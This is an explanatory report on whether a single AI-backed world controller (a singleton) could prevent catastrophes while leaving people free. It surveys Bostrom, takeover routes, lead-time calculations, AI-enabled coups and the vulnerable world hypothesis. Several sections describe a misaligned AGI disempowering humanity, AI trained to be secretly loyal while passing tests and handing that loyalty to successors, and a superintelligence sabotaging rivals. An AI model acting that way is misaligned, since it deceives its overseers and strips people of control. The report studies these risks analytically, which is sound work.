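# Rule by a single AI controller: could it keep people safe and leave them free?

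## What a singleton is, and what the argument for one claims

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough to defeat any challenge to its position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word this meaning in the early 2000s. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) adopted it because a sufficiently capable AI seems like one way to bring about such an order. Some of them claim that a single power backed by advanced AI could stop every grave threat to humanity and otherwise leave people alone to be who they are and live as they like.

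A commenter, Sebastian Hagen, stated the claim briefly in the online discussion that KatjaGrace (2014) opened with *Superintelligence 7*. He suggested giving the ruling AI values along the lines of "let human development continue normally, except for blocking existential catastrophes", meaning disasters that would wipe humanity out or permanently ruin its prospects. Hagen argued that how much power an agency holds is separate from how much it uses, so some singletons would interfere very little with the society under them. Another commenter asked how people would have any idea that such a discreet ruler existed. Hagen replied by discussing how to choose its values, which didn't answer the question.

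### The definition

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) borrowed the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with only one member. In his definition, the agency at the top can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. It must be supreme over everything within reach, so a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent colonies in space. Several singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another.

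An agency must have both powers to meet the definition, but it doesn't have to use them often. This makes the hopeful claim at least coherent, because an agency could have the power to redraw every border and still leave the borders where they are. But if the agency can defeat every threat to its supremacy, nobody outside it can force it to respect a limit. Any restraint has to come from its own makeup, such as an AI's goals or the courts and elections of a world state.

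Bostrom uses the word "agency" loosely. For him, a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine, provided that no other entity could threaten the machine's existence or thwart its plans. It could also be a moral code. If the code tells its followers to favor one another, then once enough people accept it and can check on one another well enough, holdouts do better by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. If it also prescribes enough to steer world society toward common goals, Bostrom calls the result a singleton, even with no ruler or government. According to a topic entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the general condition is that humanity behaves roughly like a coherent agent.

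World government in the ordinary sense is therefore one type of singleton among many. A singleton can also be diverse internally. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democratic state, which contains an enormous variety of people pursuing their own goals. He writes that a superintelligent machine might make itself virtually undetectable in daily life and enforce only certain background conditions, such as security. He warns against assuming that a singleton would have the vices of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity and a tendency to expand their own powers, because some would and others would not. *Singleton*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk, describes diverse forms of organisation that function "within strict limits", but also notes that a singleton might obliterate the civilisation it took over. The concept covers both cases, so someone who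 knows only that a system is a singleton knows very little about what life under it would be like.

### What one could solve, and whether one is coming

Bostrom favors a singleton of a good type because it could solve coordination problems, in which each party does what is best for itself given what the others are doing, and all end up worse off than if they had acted together. Independent powers can sign treaties, but they have no higher authority to enforce them. He lists four such problems that may matter especially for humanity's future.

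- **Arms races.** These could end in enormous destruction or extinction, particularly with future weapons based on nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). They are expensive even when no war follows.
- **A race to colonise space.** Bostrom cites a 1998 model by the economist Robin Hanson, which predicts that without a singleton the competitors would burn up the resources of space that they might otherwise have held in common.
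- **Extreme inequality.** One state, elite or individual might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everybody else or to appropriate vast resources.
- **Harmful evolution.** Selection favours whatever reproduces best, and Bostrom sees no firm reason to expect that to be what people value. A singleton could deliberately change which traits pay off.

The entry on inequality is awkward because, as Bostrom notes, whoever gained such a lead might become the singleton. He argues that a singleton created beforehand could have distributed the benefits more equitably. So the case for a singleton depends partly on who creates it and how.

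The problem of harmful evolution raises the question of how much power a singleton would need to prevent it. In KatjaGrace's discussion, one participant suggested that a singleton might be a specialist, able to restrain evolutionary pressures and nothing else, and that a project could become one with far less than control of the world economy. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that he was not even sure what a singleton with such limited capacity would mean. Bostrom's definition supports Christiano's doubt, because an agency that can prevent *any* threat to its supremacy has general power, even if it holds that power for a narrow purpose.

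The hopeful claim also goes beyond this list. Parties to an arms race would mostly prefer to stop if the others did too. A group that wants to kill as many people as possible would not, and neither would a hostile AI, so dealing with them takes detection and force as well as coordination. LessWrong's entry covers part of this with its example of a friendly AI that prevents anyone from creating unfriendly ones. Bostrom says only that a singleton can solve global coordination problems, and he warns that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation does too.

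Whether a singleton will form is a separate question from whether it would be good. Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form one. He judged this "more likely true than not", but gave no probability or date. He relies mainly on a historical trend toward higher levels of social organisation, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to multinational organisations and regional alliances. He adds that better surveillance, lie detection and AI could make a singleton easier to form, while wider use of cryptography could make centralised kinds harder to form. A catastrophe might speed up the process, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

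The trend is weaker evidence than it looks. A regional alliance generally cannot stop a determined member from leaving, so the latest items in the series lack the power that defines a singleton. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025), a preprint on AI alignment, also draws on nature, but to argue the other way. It contends that rigid top-down control creates pressure to challenge or redistribute that control, and that robust living systems are mostly decentralised. This counts against a rigid singleton, but less against one that tolerates internal variety. The analogy with organisms also does not show what a controller with unprecedented means of surveillance could sustain.

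The hypothesis does little to support the hopeful claim. A world that slowly converged on one moral code would confirm the hypothesis just as a machine dictatorship would, and a person could accept it and still expect the singleton to be terrible.

### How AI became the main candidate

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. A *superintelligence* greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field. Much of the literature, including *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016), takes its definition of the term from Bostrom.

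An *intelligence explosion* is the process that might lead quickly from AGI to superintelligence. The statistician I. J. Good gave the reasoning in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work would be better at designing machines. Its successors would be better still, and ability could grow rapidly as long as each generation could improve on the last.

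*Alignment* is the task of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on legal personality, separates the alignment problem from the control problem, which is whether people could contain or switch off a system more capable than they are. The standard example of failed alignment is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It could devastate humanity without malice, by pursuing that goal very efficiently.

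The idea that an AI might hold supreme power benevolently is older than Bostrom's note. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), a self-taught theorist of AI, used "Friendly AI" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* for systems that make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. He also described a "Sysop Scenario", in which one such AI serves as the underlying operating system of the solar system. He argued that a long enough series of independent superintelligences will eventually include an aggressor, which will overwhelm everyone who lacks an impregnable defence. He treated this as a prediction that could turn out false, and he would no longer have grounds for favouring a Sysop if somebody showed that the danger was unreal or that a Sysop would not help.

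In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) revised his account of what a Friendly AI should aim at. Bostrom's note followed a year later and treated AI as one of several routes to a singleton. AI became central in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which links superintelligence to a singleton through a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. According to the book, the first superintelligence might obtain such an advantage and would then be in a position to form a singleton. The book combines this claim with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently. An AI intelligent enough to take control of the world might therefore have almost any purpose in doing so.

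That pairing made the idea look much more dangerous than it had in 2001. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a post on a personal blog, traces how Yudkowsky went from proposing the Sysop to urging a global ban on superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought whose members expect that a superintelligence outside human control would probably end human life.

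### Whose orders the AI follows

People who argue about rule by AI often have different rulers in mind. In this report, the *controller* is the AI through which a singleton rules, and the *power-holder* is the person, group or institution, if any, whose orders the controller follows.

In one arrangement, no human is in charge and the AI rules according to its own goals. Yudkowsky's Sysop and a paperclip maximiser that has escaped its makers are both examples. In another, the AI obeys a person or a small group. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI can shift power among people without acting independently, even when it behaves as its operators intend. The paper adds that concentration of power does not by itself show that catastrophe will follow, so someone who predicts one should explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the means of correcting it fail.

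*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents these two arrangements as a dilemma. A misaligned AGI may take over for itself. An aligned AGI powerful enough to dominate humanity gives unparalleled power to the people who control it, and plausibly nobody can be trusted with that much. Better alignment reduces the first danger but not the second, because an AI can be perfectly aligned with a tyrant.

People disagree about whether a takeover by humans or by AI would be worse. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson leans toward the view that human takeover would be. He reasons that AI training can reward decent behaviour more consistently than evolution did, and that the humans willing to seize the world are likely to be among the worst people. He concedes that an AI takeover would be evidence that alignment had failed, and he calls his text a rough research note.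 He only compares the two kinds of takeover, so his argument gives no reason to welcome either.

The AI might instead answer to an institution, such as a board, a government or a coalition of governments. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a working note from a research organisation that studies advanced AI, considers how the first AGI project could turn into a de facto world government, and to whom the AGI would then be aligned. According to the note, autocracy is likely if a company builds the AGI and aligns it to the chief executive. Even if the AGI is aligned to the company's formal governance, the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or start ignoring it. Rule by an institution can in this way become rule by one person, depending on what happens when somebody gives the AI an order that the rules forbid.

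Arguments for one arrangement do not carry over to the others. Yudkowsky held in 2001 that people fear power because of their experience with humans, whom evolution shaped to abuse it, and that there is no good reason to extend this fear to minds in general. If he was right, that would count in favour of an AI that rules on its own goals. It would not be a reason to trust a president or chief executive with an obedient AI, because a human prone to abusing power would still be in charge.

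### The steps in the claim

The hopeful claim runs several propositions together, and a person could accept some of them and reject the rest.

1. *Control is won.* An AI, or the people who direct one, gets far enough ahead that nobody can stop them, and does so without setting off the kind of catastrophe that the singleton is supposed to prevent.
2. *Threats are disarmed.* The controller finds and stops whatever could do humanity grave harm, including things that people build in secret.
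3. *The controller limits itself.* Although it could direct everything, it confines itself to those threats.
4. *People stay free and remain themselves.* This takes more than an absence of interference if, as some philosophers hold, living at the mercy of an unchecked power is already a loss of freedom. It also requires that the controller's protection not gradually change who people are.
5. *The limits last.* They survive changes in the controller and its power-holder, and they survive emergencies.

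Some of these steps make each other harder to achieve. For example, a more thorough search for hidden weapons makes the second step more likely to succeed but the third harder to honour.

The claim also needs all five steps to hold. Someone who gave each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, would give the whole claim about 33 per cent (0.8 to the fifth power). Confidence in any single step, for instance that a superintelligence could disarm its rivals, is therefore not enough for confidence in the claim. These figures are only illustrative, and a low probability would not by itself defeat the case for a singleton, because a world of divided power might also fail to keep people safe and free.

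## How one actor could gain control of the world, and who it might be

Most accounts of how AI could produce a singleton begin with the first project to build AGI. In Forethought's note on world government, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that this project could become the world's de facto government without anyone planning it.

### From the first AGI to world government

MacAskill and Hadshar's argument assumes that alignment works. The AGI's makers then have to decide what it should aim at, and they would probably write a constitution or model specification describing how it should behave. No document covers every case, so somebody has to decide the remaining cases, and somebody has to be able to amend the document. According to MacAskill and Hadshar, the most obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the final say on both. The board would then have ultimate control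 over the AGI and over the systems that the project builds later.

At this stage the board controls only a very valuable product. An intelligence explosion would turn that into power over everybody else. If the AGI speeds up AI research enough, the project soon has a superintelligence and nobody else does. Unless other actors restrain it quickly, this could give it a decisive strategic advantage. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that the project might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, raise its own army very quickly, or disarm every other military power without bloodshed. It might also outmanoeuvre other countries so thoroughly that it never needs force, and could use sabotage or persuasion to keep them from building their own superintelligence. MacAskill and Hadshar call all this speculative, and they do not explain how a bloodless disarmament would work.

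The project would then determine what happened to the world. It could give power back, for example by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders, but nobody could force it to.

MacAskill and Hadshar think an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but they treat world government as only one possible result. Technical bottlenecks might slow AI down, competitors might catch up, a misaligned AI might take over, or countries might coordinate a sensible response. Which of these happens depends partly on the explosion's *speed*, its *scale* (how long the rapid progress lasts, and so how capable the AI becomes) and its *concentration* (how far the project building the AI can manage without outsiders). If another country supplies the project's chips, for instance, that country might be able to stop it. MacAskill and Hadshar say that present evidence cannot rule out an explosion that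 is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated. That is a good reason to take the scenario seriously, but it is little help in judging how probable the scenario is.

The condition that nobody checks the project quickly is hard to meet. Rivals could check it without matching its AI if they acted before its lead became unbeatable, and they would have a strong motive to do so. The note itself warns that countries outside the project might steal its models, cut corners on safety to catch up, or launch military strikes.

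### What a lead is worth

A small lead could matter a lot. Suppose we measure an AI's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, and this length doubles every four months. If one project is four months ahead of its rival, its AI can finish two-hour tasks when the rival's can finish one-hour tasks.

Now suppose that AI takes over the leader's research and makes it ten times faster, while the rival's pace stays the same. In the next four months the leader makes 40 months' worth of progress. That is ten doublings, which multiply its AI's ability by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The rival's AI doubles in ability once and reaches the level from which the leader's started. The rival is still four months behind on the calendar, but the leader's AI is now about 1,000 times as capable as the rival's, up from twice as capable. It can do about a year's work on its own, compared with two hours' work for the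 rival's. In general, if ability doubles every *d* months, the rival is *L* months behind, and the leader's research runs *s* times faster throughout those *L* months, the leader's AI ends up 2^(*sL*/*d*) times as capable as the rival's.

The result changes a great deal if the rival speeds up too. In each case below, the leader starts with an advantage of 2.

| What happens during the four months | Growth of leader's AI | Growth of rival's AI | Leader's advantage at the end |
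|---|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 2× | 2× | 2 |
| Only the leader speeds up, tenfold | 1,024× | 2× | 1,024 |
| Leader tenfold, rival fivefold, both at once | 1,024× | 32× | 64 |
| Leader tenfold at once, rival tenfold after one month | 1,024× | about 215× | about 9.5 |
| Both tenfold at once | 1,024× | 1,024× | 2 |

A rival that copies the leader's methods within a month therefore keeps the gap to about a factor of 10. If the rival takes the full four months to start its own tenfold speed-up, the two then grow at the same rate and the gap stays at a factor of about 1,000. Stealing the leader's model could close most of the gap at once, if the thief had enough computing power to run it.

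The figure of 1,000 also depends on the speed-up beginning overnight and lasting the full four months. More importantly, the calculation assumes that ten times as much research produces ten times as many doublings, although improvements usually get harder to find. If each doubling instead takes twice as much research as the one before, and the old pace held up only because research effort was growing as fast as ability, then ten times the effort would add ten times as much ability as the leader would otherwise have gained. The leader would go from 1 to 11 in four months, instead of from 1 to 2. It would end with 11 times the rival's ability, which is a serious lead but not obviously a decisive one.

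An actor also has to turn greater ability into power. An AI that can do a year's work unaided still needs factories to build an army. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not take control of the world or stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

### How long leads last today

Recent leads in AI capability have been short. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped this index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that no later model has led for as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*, the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven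 weeks. These figures are for models, so a company that replaces its own best model may lead for longer than they suggest.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the best of these models show roughly what nearly everybody can use. Epoch AI found that in 2026 they trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The gap is wider in some fields, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Epoch AI also found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

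If ability doubles every four months, a seven-week lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of about 1.3, and a seven-month lead by a factor of about 3.4. Neither looks like enough for world domination. A tenfold speed-up lasting seven months would raise the second factor to about 185,000, though this mostly shows how sensitive the calculation is to its assumptions. So the short leads of recent years are reassuring only if no leader can speed up sharply before others catch up.

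Another reason for caution is that Epoch can rank only the models it has results for, while an intelligence explosion would begin inside a company, possibly with an unreleased model. Rivals also learn from released models, for example by training on their outputs. A leader that stopped releasing its best systems might therefore pull further ahead, and the public rankings would not show it.

### Whether AI research could accelerate enough

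Progress has already sped up once. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The leading developer has changed often since then, which suggests that several developers benefited. This episode therefore resembles the case in which leader and rival speed up together.

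An explosion would need AI itself to drive the acceleration. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. In their model, better AI makes research more productive, the research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make better AI. The acceleration sustains itself if these effects multiply to more than 1.

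Rough estimates are available for two of the three effects. A given percentage increase in research effort seems to produce about the same percentage increase in algorithmic efficiency, which gives a value of 1. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to Epoch's index. The third effect is the gain in research effort from one more point on the index, and it must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

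They estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point. They base this on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on that model's abilities and risks, in which the company's staff put their productivity gain from AI at roughly fourfold. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero, and the recent Claude Opus 4.8. A gain of 9 per cent per point, compounded over 16 points, multiplies productivity by about 4. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have needed to make researchers about nine times as productive.

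Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. But the 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the effect was probably growing. They cite OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding AI internally had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of them write that the calibration is very loose and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI is already speeding up the company's own work. It adds that AI able to design its successor entirely by itself does not exist yet and is not inevitable, but could arrive sooner than most institutions are ready for.

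A decisive lead is possible even if the loop is below the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes fast progress from self-amplifying progress. In its simplest model, more productive research speeds up progress without changing whether improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next. The worked example above needs only a speed-up that is large and lasts long enough, whether or not improvements compound. Conversely, a loop just above the threshold might accelerate so slowly that rivals have plenty of time to respond.

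Bottlenecks could keep the speed-up small or brief. If training an AI involves two equally expensive processes, and AI researchers make one of them free, the total cost only halves. Many recent improvements in algorithms deliver their full benefit only with more computing power, so a project with brilliant AI researchers and no additional chips might stall. The speed-up might also stay narrow, which Cunningham and colleagues consider more likely in the near term. Progress would be rapid in software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and much slower in messier fields. Such an AI might be very good at hacking but still unable to run an economy or plan the occupation of a country.

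The forecasts the paper cites also fall well short of a tenfold speed-up. In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that effective compute, a measure combining hardware with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 8 per cent. In the worked example, a threefold speed-up by the leader alone would produce a factor of 8.

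### Companies, governments and coalitions

MacAskill and Hadshar consider three kinds of project and think a private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world. The company's home government starts with far more hard power. It can monitor the company and, if the company is becoming extremely powerful, take control or threaten to.

A government that runs its own project has no such authority above it, though other countries could threaten war or refuse to supply parts for making chips unless they get access to the AI. A coalition of governments would be harder to stop this way because it would have more hard power, could include the entire chip supply chain, and would leave fewer potential enemies outside. This ranking covers only what each kind of project could do if it built AGI first. A coalition is not necessarily the most likely future ruler, since someone would first have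 to assemble it.

According to Epoch's figures, all the leading models come from the United States, so a leading American company's closest competitors are mostly under the same government. If that government took over several of these companies at once, it would merge projects that may be only weeks apart, while the nearest Chinese project might be seven months behind. A takeover that stops a company from ruling the world could therefore give the government a much longer lead than the company had.

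Ranking companies last also assumes that governments notice in time and remain independent enough to act. Cunningham and colleagues warn that regulators and democratic procedures might lag behind accelerating AI, and that a small gap in technical skill between developers could become a large gap in power. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar described how the public could lose power without a takeover. She compared AI systems to workers. A company with a large AI workforce could grow to 10 or 100 times its effective size while its competitors stayed the same. It could then strike better deals, turn public opinion against its opponents, and become hard to refuse.

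In her example, the United States still holds elections. Parties use biased AI systems from large technology companies to help choose candidates. The candidates compete by promising handouts to voters who no longer have jobs. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. People have lost the leverage their labour gave them, but they are getting richer, so few object.

Hadshar acknowledges that almost everyone, including some of today's elites, would lose out if a tiny group held all the power, so they have a strong reason to work together to prevent it. She doubts they would succeed, because people may not understand what is happening until they have lost their leverage. In her milder scenarios, a fairly broad set of companies and governments would hold power and could still block one another, so there would be no singleton.

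### Seizing a state from within

A government could lead the race to AGI and then lose control of the state to a few of its own people. A coup today needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep working, so it fails if enough of them refuse. Hadshar told Qureshi that this need for cooperation limits what anyone can attempt, and that she expects AI to remove the limit. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how a small group could replace the people whose help it would otherwise need with AI.

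One route is AI that is openly loyal to a single leader. A head of state could gradually replace soldiers, police and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. Each replacement might pass for ordinary modernisation. Eventually, almost no one would be left who could stop an illegal order by refusing to carry it out.

Somebody at an AI developer could also train a system to be secretly loyal to them while behaving normally in tests. If the army then adopted the system, that person would have power over the army without holding any official position in it. AI systems that help to build their successors might pass the loyalty on, so a single act of sabotage could affect later systems too. This weakens the case for ranking companies last, because a government might take over a company and find that the company's AI still obeyed someone else.

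The remaining route is exclusive access. The heads of a project could keep its most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack, persuade or design weapons, while everyone who might resist had only weaker AI. The lead-time calculation applies here within a single country. If AI were improving very quickly, a lead of a few months over courts, legislators and the rest of the army might be enough. Exclusive access would also make hidden loyalties harder to detect, because nobody outside the project would have AI good enough to look for them.

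Defences against one group can help another. Hadshar pointed out in the same interview that audits for hidden loyalties could stop a company from staging a coup, but could also stop a well-meaning company from adding a way to disable its AI if a government abused it. Similarly, government oversight of AI companies reduces the danger from the companies but makes it easier for officials to abuse their own position.

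A successful coup gives a group control of only one state. But if that state is home to the leading AGI project, the group also gains the project's lead over every other country. One person could therefore take over a state first and then the world, even if they weren't strong enough to defeat other states at the outset.

### Why better alignment can increase the danger

Each of these routes requires an AI that reliably does what the plotters want. Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that progress in alignment can therefore make catastrophic misuse easier.

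Their dilemma also includes the risk that a misaligned AGI takes over for itself. Their argument relies on the *instrumental convergence thesis*, the claim that some means, such as power and resources, are useful for almost any goal. A misaligned AGI would then have a reason to disempower humanity whatever its goals were, because people might otherwise interfere. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin has objected that extreme power need not serve a goal better than moderate power does, and that seizing it has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the downsides would be small for an AGI far superior to people. They add that developers have incentives to build AI with open-ended goals, which more power would nearly always help it achieve.

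Another objection is that an AGI might have no consistent goal to maximise. Training might instead give it a collection of habits triggered by different situations, much as people often act on rules of thumb. The paper replies that planning is so useful that any AI worth calling an AGI could probably plan, and that an AI that can plan would see the value of power. It claims only that its argument is credible, and says that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

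Whoever controlled an aligned AGI could use it to take power by stealth or by manipulating populations into accepting them as leaders. Sharing access would not necessarily help, since anyone with access might try to subjugate the rest. A badly aligned AGI would be a poor tool for a dictator because its operators could not count on it to carry out their plans.

Both risks depend on an AGI being powerful enough to dominate humanity. If several projects had AGIs of similar strength, the others might be able to stop one that was misaligned or controlled by a would-be dictator. For this reason, some people would rather preserve a balance of power.

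Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that there is a trade-off between the risks of misalignment and misuse, and that its terms depend on circumstances. They think some forms of alignment could in principle avoid making misuse easier, but they argue that many current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly do make it easier.

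## What the controller would have to disarm, and how

Once in power, the controller still has to find and stop whatever could gravely harm humanity. How hard that is depends on what the threats are. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a widely cited attempt to classify them, examines what kind of policing and government could protect a civilisation from its own inventions.

### The urn of inventions

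Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it, either invariably or by default. Nobody can put a ball back, because discoveries can't be un-invented. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball so far through luck rather than careful policy.

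Bostrom illustrates this with nuclear weapons. A bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. The physicist Leo Szilard could not have known this in 1933, when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines a world where some glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough. In that case, Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, since warning his colleagues would have spread the idea and others would have discovered it anyway. Governments might have confiscated glass and raided homes, but people would still have destroyed many cities.

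The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's fuller wording, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

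The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake. And people's motives vary. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

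### Four kinds of vulnerability

In a *Type-1* vulnerability, mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual makes disaster extremely likely. The glass-and-battery bomb is the standard example. The more damage each use does, the less easy the technology has to be. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same five could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

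In a *Type-2a* vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". During the Cold War, both superpowers hid nuclear missiles on submarines, so neither could count on destroying the other's weapons before they were fired. If submarines had been easy to track, whichever side struck first might have escaped mostly unharmed, and each would have had reason to fear an imminent strike by the other.

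A *Type-2b* vulnerability arises when many people each do a little damage that adds up to devastation. In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is so sensitive that the planet warms by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius. No single polluter could cause this, but each has a reason to keep polluting.

A *Type-0* vulnerability is a disastrous accident that better coordination would not have prevented, because the people in charge would have gone ahead anyway. Bostrom imagines a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. American scientists made an error of this general kind in 1954, when they expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. A controller cannot disarm this threat by watching other people, since it might make the fatal miscalculation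 itself.

### Why policing and governance do different jobs

Bostrom lists four possible ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, change people's motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. He expects little from the first two.

Halting all technological development would mean stopping nearly all inventive activity, and he considers the resulting stagnation itself an existential catastrophe. It makes more sense to hold back particular technologies, such as laser uranium enrichment, and to speed up protective ones, such as disease monitoring, though this may only buy time.

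Changing motives could help if a few governments were the problem, but it would do little about a Type-1 vulnerability. Suppose devastation could take anywhere from one to 100,000 willing destroyers, with each power of ten in that range equally likely. Halving the number of willing destroyers covers about 0.3 of those five powers of ten, so it removes about 6 per cent of the risk. Bostrom's rough estimate is 5 or 10 per cent.

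That leaves policing and governance. Preventive policing acts on individuals, so it can stop someone from building a bomb at home. It cannot stop a government from launching a first strike, because the government commands the police. It might make war worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. Global governance acts on states, so it could ban first-strike weapons or make every country cut its emissions, but it would not by itself detect someone building a bomb at home.

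Some threats require both policing and governance. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, one country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everybody else, and some authority would have to compel it to. Bostrom concludes that the two together could stabilise most vulnerabilities.

A singleton has much of the governance by definition, because it can overrule any state, but it does not necessarily have the policing. A lone attacker could destroy a city without threatening the singleton's supremacy, so a singleton could be unchallengeable and still fail to protect people from such attacks. Bostrom's argument also does not require the authority to be legitimate. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be enough in theory for one superpower to become dominant and impose a solution in an emergency.

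### Taking apart an arsenal

To eliminate a dangerous capability, a controller has to find it, disable it, verify that it is gone, and watch for its return. State arsenals are the easier targets because they are few (Bostrom counts nine states with nuclear weapons) and depend on large facilities.

The controller would need to know where every weapon is and who can fire it. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986. According to the former war planner Daniel Ellsberg, the United States delegated launch authority several levels down the chain of command for part of the Cold War. Submarines are the hardest part of an arsenal to locate, though Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet as saying that the United States once knew exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were.

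Nuclear states could agree to dismantle their own weapons, or the controller could disable them by force. To do it by force, the controller would have to disable nearly all of the weapons before anyone could order or carry out a launch. But a controller able to do that could also strike first without fear of retaliation, so any nuclear state that saw this coming would have a reason to fire while it still could. The bloodless disarmament that MacAskill and Hadshar imagine would therefore need either complete surprise or terms that every nuclear state preferred to a fight.

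To verify disarmament, inspectors have to compare what they find with what each state could have produced. An inspection that accounted for 99.9 per cent of the warheads that existed in 1986 would still have missed 70. Bostrom would make inspections as intrusive as necessary, or let the global authority keep some nuclear weapons as a buffer against anyone who cheats. A reserve makes small errors easier to survive but leaves the controller with the only acknowledged nuclear arsenal.

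The controller would have to keep watching indefinitely, because people would still know how to build nuclear weapons after the existing ones were destroyed. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, quotes Ted Taylor, who designed American nuclear weapons and thought that a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to build for anyone who had the plutonium. Long-term monitoring is manageable because fissile material is scarce, so a controller can concentrate on reactors, enrichment plants and stockpiles. A cheaper or more compact way to enrich uranium would make monitoring less manageable.

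### Laboratories, software and knowledge

Small laboratories are numerous and hard to spot. According to Bostrom, whether a state could intercept an attack in time depends on how long it takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether anyone can tell them apart from activities that should remain legal. The last condition is especially hard to meet in biology, where a vaccine researcher and a would-be mass murderer might use the same machines. The controller would need to know enough science to recognise a dangerous step, and would also need to judge what the person intended.

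Disabling is harder too, because a controller can confiscate equipment but not knowledge. It can only keep people who have the knowledge away from the materials, or restrain them. Verification would never be complete, because there is no declared stock to check against and no inspection could show that nobody anywhere has the recipe. The controller would therefore have to rely almost entirely on continuous watching.

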